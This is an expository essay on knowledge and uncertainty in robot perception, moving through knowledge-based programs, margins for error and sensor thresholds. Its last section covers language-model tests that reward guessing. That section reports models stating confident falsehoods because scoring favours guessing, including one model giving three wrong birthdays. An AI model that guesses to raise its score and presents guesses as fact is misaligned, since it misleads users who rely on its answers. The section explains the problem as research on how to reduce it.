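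The same dependence can make a knowledge-based program impossible to implement. In an example from the same paper, Alice and Bob are going on a picnic, and each will bring either wine or cheese. They cannot talk to each other beforehand. Cheese is cheaper, so each brings cheese if they know that there will be wine, and otherwise brings wine. Suppose some pair of rules implements this program, and Alice and Bob can each work out from the rules what both will bring. If there will be wine, both know it, so both bring cheese and there is no wine. If there will be no wine, neither can know that there will be, so both bring wine. Both cases are contradictory, so no such pair of rules exists.

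It is also hard to tell whether a program has this defect. Huang and van der Meyden prove that the question is NP-hard for some fixed single-agent program. No known method solves such problems quickly in every environment.

### Asking only for a sufficient condition

A knowledge-based program requires the robot to act when it knows p and only then. In 1998 Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses proposed a weaker kind of specification, which drops the first half of that requirement. It uses *local propositions*, which are conditions that depend only on the agent's own state, such as "the reading is at least 4". If x is the local proposition that triggers the action, the two specifications are:

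- knowledge-based program: x is true exactly when the agent knows p
- sound local proposition: if x is true, the agent knows p

On the track, only the rule that reports from 3 satisfies the stronger specification for a robot with no memory. Both that rule and the rule that reports from 4 satisfy the weaker one.

The weaker specification is soundness, which requires that x is never true when p is false. If it holds, every state in which x is true carries p, so on the correlational account the agent knows p in those states. A designer who can prove that her rule never gives a false report does not have to prove separately that the reports count as knowledge.

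But the specification also has a trivial solution, in which x is always false. Every specification of this type therefore has an implementation, though often a useless one. The trivial solution is also dangerous for robot A, which moves until x is true and so never halts if x is never true. It keeps driving when it gets no report, like the corridor robot in front of the glass door. Huang and van der Meyden note that a blind A could run into B even if B never left its starting place.

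Rules can also be useless in less extreme cases. Huang and van der Meyden mention an earlier analysis of a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, which found a situation where the protocol does not use available knowledge. Among sound conditions, they prefer those that are true more often, because these let the agent act more often when it is safe to do so.

Huang and van der Meyden choose good conditions one at a time, in an order set by the designer. The computer first finds a condition for robot A while allowing both robots to move or halt at any time, and gets "the reading is at least 3". It then adds this rule to its description of the world and finds a condition for robot B, "the reading is at least 7". The result also implements the original knowledge-based program, so the method misses nothing in this example, though they say that it does not always do so well.

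The method also works for the picnic, even though no exact rule exists there. If Alice's condition comes first, Bob might still bring anything, so Alice cannot count on there being wine and brings some. The computer already has Alice's rule when it comes to Bob's condition, so Bob knows there will be wine and brings cheese. In the end, Alice also knows there will be wine, since she is bringing it, but her incomplete rule does not act on that knowledge. If it did, she would bring cheese and the picnic would have no wine.

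### Stopping inside a goal

A robot that misses a truth now may still have time to act on it later. In motion planning, for example, a robot has to stop somewhere within a goal region, and a rule called a *termination condition* determines when it stops. The condition is sound if the robot never stops outside the goal. It is complete if, on every run, the robot eventually stops inside the goal, even if it fails to recognise some earlier moments when it was there.

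*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives an example in which the environment pushes a robot forward along an endless track, never by more than one position at a time. The robot can only halt, and after that nothing can move it. Its sensor can again be wrong by 1, and its goal is to stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Halting on the first reading of 3 or more is a sound and complete solution. The robot may miss its chance at 2 and again at 3, but at 4 every possible reading is at least 3. (It does have to reach the goal, so this assumes that the environment keeps pushing until it halts.)

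A goal consisting only of positions 2 and 3 would have no such solution, even for a robot that remembered every reading. Suppose the robot reads 0 at the start and then 2, 2 and 2. It might have moved to position 1 and stayed there, in which case it must not halt, or it might have moved through 1 and 2 to 3, in which case it must halt before the next push. Its memory is the same in both cases. By the same reasoning, if a sensor can be wrong by e positions, the goal must be at least 2e + 1 positions long.

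*Towards knowledge-level analysis of motion planning* (Brafman, Latombe and Shoham, 1993) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a plan to have a sound and complete termination condition. These conditions cover a class of simple motion plans in spaces of any number of dimensions, with uncertainty in both sensing and control. *Applications of a logic of knowledge to motion planning under uncertainty* (Brafman, Latombe and colleagues, 1997) uses a logic of knowledge and time to give general conditions for a much broader range of problems.

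The 1997 paper also defines a sense in which sound termination conditions can be optimal, and shows that the optimal ones provide a natural example of knowledge-based programs with more than one implementation. A designer can therefore tell the robot to stop when it knows it is in the goal without determining when it will stop.

*Reasoning About Knowledge* explains how this happens on the track. The program is "halt if you know that you are at 2, 3 or 4", and the robot remembers only its current reading. One implementation halts only on a reading of 3. Under this rule, the robot can be at 4, read 5 and continue to 5 or 6. Because it can reach 5, a reading of 4 does not rule out that position, so the robot does not know that it is in the goal and is right not to halt. It may cross the goal without ever reading 3, in which case it never halts.

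The other implementation halts on readings of 3, 4 and 5. The robot then never gets past position 4, so a reading of 5 guarantees that it is at 4, and a reading of 4 guarantees that it is at 3 or 4. On all three readings, it therefore knows that it is in the goal. This rule is sound and complete, while the rule that halts only on 3 is sound but incomplete. In both cases, the rule determines which positions the robot can reach, and those positions determine which readings justify halting.

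A designer who cautiously extends the rule one reading at a time can therefore introduce errors. Adding 4 to the rule that halts only on 3 makes it unsound, because the robot can be at 4, read 5, move on to 5, read 4 and halt outside the goal. Adding 5 as well makes the rule sound again. Requiring more evidence before stopping is not always safer, since a robot that stops less readily can get into more situations.

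Adding a clock removes the ambiguity. At time 3, a reading of 4 shows that the robot is at position 3, so the program requires it to halt. The rule that halts only on a reading of 3 therefore no longer implements the program. *Reasoning About Knowledge* reports that only one behaviour then implements the program, and that the robot always stops in the goal.

### Margins for error

On the correlational account, a robot at position 2 that reads 3 knows that it is not at position 1. Timothy Williamson's theory of inexact knowledge, developed in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), suggests otherwise. Suppose a person on the track judges her position by eye and cannot reliably tell one position from the next. She is at 2 and believes that she is at 2 or higher. If she had been at 1, things would have looked almost the same, and she might have formed the same belief, which would have been false.

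Her belief is therefore not safe in Pritchard's sense. Weatherson (2004) explains in *Luminous Margins* that Williamson's argument relies on the principle that only safe beliefs count as knowledge. By this principle, she knows that she is at least at 2 only if this would still be true one position away, which requires her to be at 3 or beyond. Williamson calls such a requirement a *margin for error*.

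If the robot needed the same margin, reporting at readings of 3 or more would not always produce knowledge, because the robot sometimes reads 3 at position 2. The designer would have to raise the threshold to 4, which guarantees that the robot is at position 3 or higher. That threshold looked needlessly cautious without the margin, but it would be the lowest one that works with it.

Williamson also uses margins to argue against positive introspection, the S5 law that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it. *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge* (Dokic and Égré, 2009) explains that he derives a contradiction by combining this law with a description of approximate knowledge and some further principles. A version for the track follows.

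1. The person is at position 5 and knows that she is not at 0.
2. She knows about her own margin. In particular, she knows that if she were at 1, she would not know that she was not at 0.
3. By positive introspection, she knows that she knows that she is not at 0.
4. She can therefore infer, and so come to know, that she is not at 1.
5. Repeating the argument, she comes to know that she is not at 2, 3, 4 or 5.

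But she is at 5, and nobody can know something false. At least one of the assumptions must be wrong, and Williamson rejects positive introspection.

Defenders of the correlational account cannot agree, because K(x, p) obeys positive introspection. They have to reject the margin instead, and they have a good reason to do so for the robot. At position 1 the sensor cannot give 3, so the robot would not have reported that it was at least at 2. Its report at position 2 therefore could not have been false, which makes it safe without a margin. Safety requires a margin only if the agent might still have held the same belief had the facts been slightly different.

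In *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, Cohen (2023) objects to the argument even as it applies to people. In his view, a margin for error describes what someone learns from one inexact perceptual event, not everything the person knows. When the stationary robot reads 2 and then 4, each reading alone leaves a range of positions open, but the robot's memory of both leaves only position 3, with no margin on either side.

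If Cohen is right, the argument about the person goes wrong when its first step is repeated. Someone at 2 may be unable to tell by looking that she is not at 1. But by that stage the person is supposed to have ruled out 1 by inference, so a principle about what she can see no longer limits what she knows. A defender of Williamson could reply that conclusions drawn from inexact perception are inexact too. The robot example shows that this is not always so, but it depends on a strict limit to the sensor's error, and human eyesight may have no such limit.

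Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, raises another problem, which is that sometimes the quantity a person is judging could not easily have been different. If someone had bolted the robot to the floor at position 2, it would not be at 1 in any nearby situation, so "the position is at least 2" would be true in all of them. Safety would then provide no argument for a margin, however blurred the robot's perception was. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, defends the margin-for-error premise against its critics.

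How a machine reads its own sensor also matters. *Margins and Errors*, which applies Williamson's argument to measuring instruments, assumes that a person using a digital scale can read its number exactly. The paper calls this assumption much less plausible for a pointer on a dial, because people judge the pointer's position between two marks imperfectly by eye. The robot's register either holds 3 or doesn't, so a circuit connected to it is like the person with the digital scale. If electrical noise could change the value on its way to the circuit, the designer would have to treat the circuit's input as a second inexact reading.

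A margin can still be good engineering when the designer is unsure how large the error can be. If the sensor could be wrong by 2, it might read 3 at position 1. The rule that reports from 3 would then be unsound, and the rule that reports from 4 would match exactly what a single reading carries. So a designer who has tested a sensor a thousand times and never seen an error greater than 1 might report from 4 in case the next error is larger. Her rule will miss more truths at positions 2, 3 and 4, and she is still assuming that no error will reach 3.

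## Choosing a threshold when sensors are only probably right

The sound rules for the robot on the track assumed a strict limit on the sensor's error. Engineers more often model sensor error with a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which large errors are rare but an error of any size is possible. Any reading can then occur whether or not something blocks the path, so no reading rules out either possibility. By the correlational test, the robot never knows whether its path is blocked, however good its sensor is. Taking more readings doesn't change this, because all of them could be wrong.

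Suppose the corridor robot has a sensor whose readings average 0 when the path is clear and 2 when something blocks it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A designer could keep the strict test by declaring very large errors impossible, much as Dretske leaves a broken instrument off the list. If the robot took 100 readings a second in a clear corridor, a reading above 7 would turn up about once in 250 years. She could reasonably ignore that possibility, and a reading above 7 would then carry the fact that the path is blocked. But when there is an obstacle, only about one reading in 3.5 million is above 7, so the robot would run into almost everything. To get useful reports from this sensor, she has to accept that some of them will be false.

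### The price of each threshold

Suppose perception reports an obstacle whenever the reading is above a threshold. Three possible thresholds have these error rates:

| Threshold | False reports when the path is clear | Misses when the path is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 84.1% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 makes false reports more than a hundred times rarer, but the robot then misses most obstacles. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once.

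The designer can choose between them if she knows what each error costs. Let Pr be the probability of an obstacle given the reading. Reporting one has an expected cost of (1 − Pr) × C(false report), and staying silent has an expected cost of Pr × C(miss). Reporting is therefore cheaper when

Pr > C(false report) / (C(false report) + C(miss))

If a false report and a miss are equally bad, perception should report an obstacle when one is more likely than not to be there. If a false report is nine times as bad as a miss, the probability of an obstacle has to exceed 90%.

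To apply this rule, the designer has to convert readings into probabilities. At a reading of r, the bell curve for a blocked path is e^(2r − 2) times as high as the curve for a clear one. If something blocks the path half the time, this ratio is the odds of an obstacle. The odds are even at a reading of 1, about 7.4 to 1 at a reading of 2 (a probability of 88%), and about 55 to 1 at a reading of 3 (98%). A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which requires a reading of about 2.1. With that threshold, the robot falsely reports an obstacle 1.8% of the time when the path is clear and misses 54% of obstacles.

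If a miss costs 1 and a false report costs 9, the best threshold is 2.1, even though the robot then misses more than half of all obstacles. The average cost per reading is 0.35 at that threshold and almost the same at 2, so the designer doesn't need to know the costs exactly. It rises to 0.43 at a threshold of 3 and 0.79 at a threshold of 1. A robot that never reported an obstacle would have an average cost of 0.5, so a badly chosen threshold can make using a working sensor worse than having no sensor.

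The right threshold also depends on how often the corridor is blocked. If something blocks the path only 1% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 99, and with the same penalties for error, the threshold rises to about 4.4. The robot then misses more than 99% of obstacles. If its designer kept the threshold at 2, about four in five of its obstacle reports would be false.

A designer who uses probabilities still has to make assumptions about the world. Beyond listing the possible situations, she now needs to know how often each one occurs and how the sensor's errors are distributed. For example, if the standard deviation is really 1.5, a threshold of 2.1 gives false reports about 8% of the time in a clear corridor.

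A defender of the correlational account could point out that, if these assumptions are right, a reading of 2 does carry the fact that obstacles accompany 88% of such readings. But this fact holds even when the path is clear, so carrying it does not amount to knowing that the path is blocked.

### Two uses of one reading

If the robot responds to an obstacle by calling the caretaker to remove it, a false report might be nine times as bad as a miss, because a false report wastes his time, while after a miss the robot can call him later. Suppose the same robot also uses its sensor to decide when to brake. A miss may then be nine times as bad as a false report, because a collision does much more harm than a needless stop.

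Under the cost rule, the robot should then brake when the probability of an obstacle exceeds 10%, which corresponds to a reading of about −0.1. The error rates swap, to 54% false reports and 1.8% misses. At a reading of 1, the robot should brake but not call the caretaker.

A one-bit register cannot serve both purposes. The designer can add a second bit, or have perception pass on the probability so that each part of the action circuit can apply its own threshold. Kaelbling and Rosenschein proposed developing perception separately from action. This is harder when perception sets a single bit, because choosing the threshold requires the designer to judge how the robot will use that bit.

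If the register passes on the probability that something is blocking the path, it can hold 0.9 when the path is clear and still be working correctly, since this should happen one time in ten. An engineer can find a fault only by collecting many occasions when the register held 0.9 and checking whether something blocked the path on about 90% of them. If the register passes this check at every value, its probabilities are *calibrated*.

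Calibration isn't enough, because a register that always held 0.5 would be calibrated in a corridor blocked half the time. To compare two registers, an engineer can use a *strictly proper scoring rule*, a formula that penalises inaccurate probabilities and gives an agent the lowest expected penalty when it states the probability it assigns. Many formulas do this, and Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right one for an agent depends on the decisions it expects to face. If the register controls only the brakes, holding 0.6 instead of 0.8 makes no difference, because the robot brakes either way, but holding 0.05 when the evidence supports 0.15 matters, because the robot then fails to brake.

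### Combining uncertain reports

Suppose a robot's delivery route runs through ten corridors, and its perception system reports that each is clear. If each report has a 95% chance of being true and their errors are independent, the chance that the whole route is clear is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A robot that relied on any claim more than 90% likely to be true could rely on each report but not on all ten together. Dretske avoided this problem, among others, by requiring certainty.

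The 60% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If they always occurred together, all ten reports would be true 95% of the time, and if no two ever occurred together, only 50% of the time. For a 95% chance that the route is clear with independent errors, each report must have about a 99.5% chance of being true. If each corridor is blocked half the time, a clear report is that reliable only when the reading is below about −1.65. In a clear corridor, 95% of readings are higher than that, so the robot would almost never find a route it could rely on.

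New information can also overturn an uncertain conclusion. Take the staircase lamp that is on exactly when its two switches are in different positions, and suppose each switch is up 10% of the time, independently of the other. If a robot senses only one of the switches and finds it up, the probability that the lamp is on is 90%, because the other switch is probably down. But if it then senses that the other switch is up too, the lamp is certainly off.

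This is why spatial monotonicity fails for probabilities, as Rosenschein and Kaelbling recognised when they extended their theory. If two engineers each built a detector for a different switch, both could correctly claim 90% for the lamp, but a machine combining the detectors would be wrong every time both were on.

Rosenschein and Michal Irani, a visiting student, responded with an approach based on *stable probabilities*, in which the designer asserts bounds on the probability of certain propositions given partial information about the agent's state. They built a prototype tool that derived circuits part by part from these assertions, as Ruler had done from descriptions without probabilities.

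The name suggests a bound that still holds when the designer accounts for the rest of the machine. Suppose the corridor robot gets a second, yes-or-no obstacle detector that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the first sensor's. With even prior odds, a reading of 3 on the first sensor makes an obstacle 98% likely. If the second detector reads no, the probability falls to 93%. The designer can therefore assert that an obstacle is at least 93% likely when the first sensor reads 3, whatever the second detector shows.

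This kind of stability leads to more missed truths. To keep the probability above 90% even when the second detector disagrees, the designer has to raise the first sensor's threshold from 2.1 to about 2.8, which increases the misses from 54% to 79%. In other cases no useful bound exists. When the first switch is up, there is no guaranteed minimum probability that the lamp is on, because the second switch may be up too. The same is true of two sensors with normally distributed errors, since an extreme enough reading from one can outweigh any reading from the other.

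### Giving every situation a weight

A designer can avoid some of these losses by combining all the evidence before perception outputs anything. Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Hector Levesque worked out a logic for this in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*. They assign a weight to each situation the agent considers possible. The agent's degree of belief in a fact is the total weight of the situations where the fact is true, divided by the total weight of all the possible situations. After a sensor reading, the agent multiplies each situation's weight by the probability of that reading in that situation.

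Suppose the corridor robot starts with equal weights on "blocked" and "clear". A reading of 2 makes the weight of "blocked" about 7.4 times that of "clear", so the robot's degree of belief in an obstacle is 88%. A second reading of 2 multiplies the ratio by 7.4 again, raising the degree of belief to 98%.

Bacchus and colleagues distinguish this from knowledge with an example. If a sensor's error is never more than 2 and its readings all lie between 2.8 and 3.1, the agent knows that the true value is between 1.1 and 4.8. A hundred more readings of 3 would not change that range, although they ought to make the agent more confident that the value is close to 3. *On Plans With Loops and Noise* (Belle, 2018) defines knowledge within this framework as a degree of belief of 1. With normally distributed errors, the corridor robot's belief can get as close to 1 as we like without reaching it.

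Extra readings can reduce both kinds of error at once, which a change of threshold cannot do. Suppose false reports are again nine times as bad as misses, and the robot averages four readings with independent errors. The best threshold for the average is about 1.27. False reports fall from 1.8% to 0.5%, and misses fall from 54% to 7%. But the robot has to wait for four readings before it acts.

The agent must also consider how it got a reading. In another example from the same paper, a light may be on or off and a book may or may not be in the room, and the agent considers all four combinations equally likely. Its sensor can detect the book only when the light is on. If it detects the book, the light must therefore be on, but an agent that learned only that the book was in the room would still give the light a 50% chance of being on. If the sensor doesn't detect the book, the agent can rule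 out only the combination in which the light is on and the book is in the room, which leaves a one in three chance that the book is there.

Keeping these weights can take a lot of computation. A building with 30 doors has over a billion combinations of open and shut doors, so a robot that has to respond quickly needs to approximate the weights or treat the doors separately.

A designer who works with weights also has to decide what counts as a successful plan. Belle considers an agent that chops at a tree until it falls. The tree may be wooden and need one chop (weight 0.4), wooden and need two chops (weight 0.4), or metal, in which case chopping has no effect (weight 0.2). The plan works in situations with a total weight of 0.8, so it passes if the designer requires 0.7. It also passes a different standard, which requires the plan to work in each situation that weighs more than 0.3.

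Belle doesn't think there is one preferred definition of a correct plan, but the second standard has a serious weakness. If the designer described the trees in more detail and got a hundred situations that each weighed 0.01, none would weigh more than 0.3, so any plan would pass, including one that never worked.

### James and Levi on the risk of error

Philosophers have asked how cautious a believer should be, leaving aside any practical use of the belief. William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1897) that believing truths and avoiding errors are two separate aims. Someone who believed nothing would avoid all error, like a reporting rule that is sound because it never reports anything. James was replying to W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle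 forever rather than risk a single wound. He thought that evidence alone could not settle how to weigh the two aims, and that people's temperaments settle it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* gives a true belief a positive value, R, and a false one a negative value, which we can call −W. If suspending judgement is worth 0, believing p has the higher expected value when the probability of p exceeds W / (R + W). This is the designer's rule, with W as the loss from a false report and R as the loss from a miss. Clifford would make W very large compared with R.

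Isaac Levi developed a more detailed theory in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Levi's believer values information as well as truth, and can accept a weaker answer, such as "room 1 or room 2", instead of giving a definite answer or none. An *index of caution*, k, between 0 and 1, determines how much risk of error the believer accepts for the sake of information. A lower k means more caution.

Suppose a question has n possible answers that are equally informative. Levi's rule amounts to giving a belief 1 point if it is true, plus k times the fraction of answers it rules out. Ruling out one more answer gains k/n points and lowers the chance of being right by that answer's probability. The believer should therefore rule out every answer whose probability is less than k/n.

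For example, a delivery robot's parcel may be in any of four rooms, with probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%.

| k | Rules out rooms with a probability below | Belief | Chance that the belief is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | room 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | room 1 or 2 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | room 1, 2 or 3 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | no view | 0% |

Levi's believer accepts a single answer to each question and everything that follows from it. This avoids the problem with the ten corridors, as long as the believer treats the state of the whole route as one question. But the result depends on how the designer words the question. With k at 0.5, the robot's answer to "which room is it in?" is "room 1 or room 2". The question "is it in room 2?" has only two possible answers, so the cut-off rises to 25%. Room 2 has a probability of 15%, so the robot answers "no". A designer who follows Levi therefore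 has to fix the questions as well as the level of caution.

Giving up a belief is simpler than forming one. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) points out that truth and information both matter in Levi's account of forming beliefs, but only information matters in his account of abandoning them. This makes sense because dropping a belief cannot introduce a new error. A robot that deletes "room 1 or room 2" from its memory may lose useful information, but it doesn't come to believe anything false.

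### Tests that reward guessing

The rule for choosing a threshold also applies to how developers test language models, which are networks trained to produce text. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". The threshold for answering is then a probability of 0, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

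In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this helps to explain why models still state plausible falsehoods, since developers optimise their models to do well on such tests. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

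They propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, which gives the same 9-to-1 ratio as for the robot that calls the caretaker. If a model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t), which is above 0 only when c is greater than t. Guessing a birthday at random gains an average of 1/365 of a point under the usual marking, but loses an average of almost 9 points with a target of 0.9.

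Stating the target in the question also lets the same model do best at every target, because it can answer whenever its confidence exceeds the target it is given. If different tests used different penalties without stating them, a model suited to one would answer too often or too rarely on another. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties would ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

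The arithmetic shows that guessing raises scores on these tests, but not how many of a model's false statements result from this incentive. Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to an earlier stage, when the model learns from a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They argue that such errors survive later training because the marking scheme rewards guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about marking and adds that rewarding long, confident answers during training has a similar effect.

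Experimental evidence supports the claim that models respond to such incentives. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training several models with an adjustable reward for saying "I don't know". Changing the reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The experiment tested rewards during training, so it doesn't show whether developers would train their models differently if the popular tests were marked differently.

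A confidence target also works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose a model is 95% confident in each of a set of answers, but only 60% of them are right. With a target of 0.9, it would answer every question and lose an average of 3 points on each. Under the usual marking, it would gain an average of 0.6 points, with no penalty for its overconfidence.
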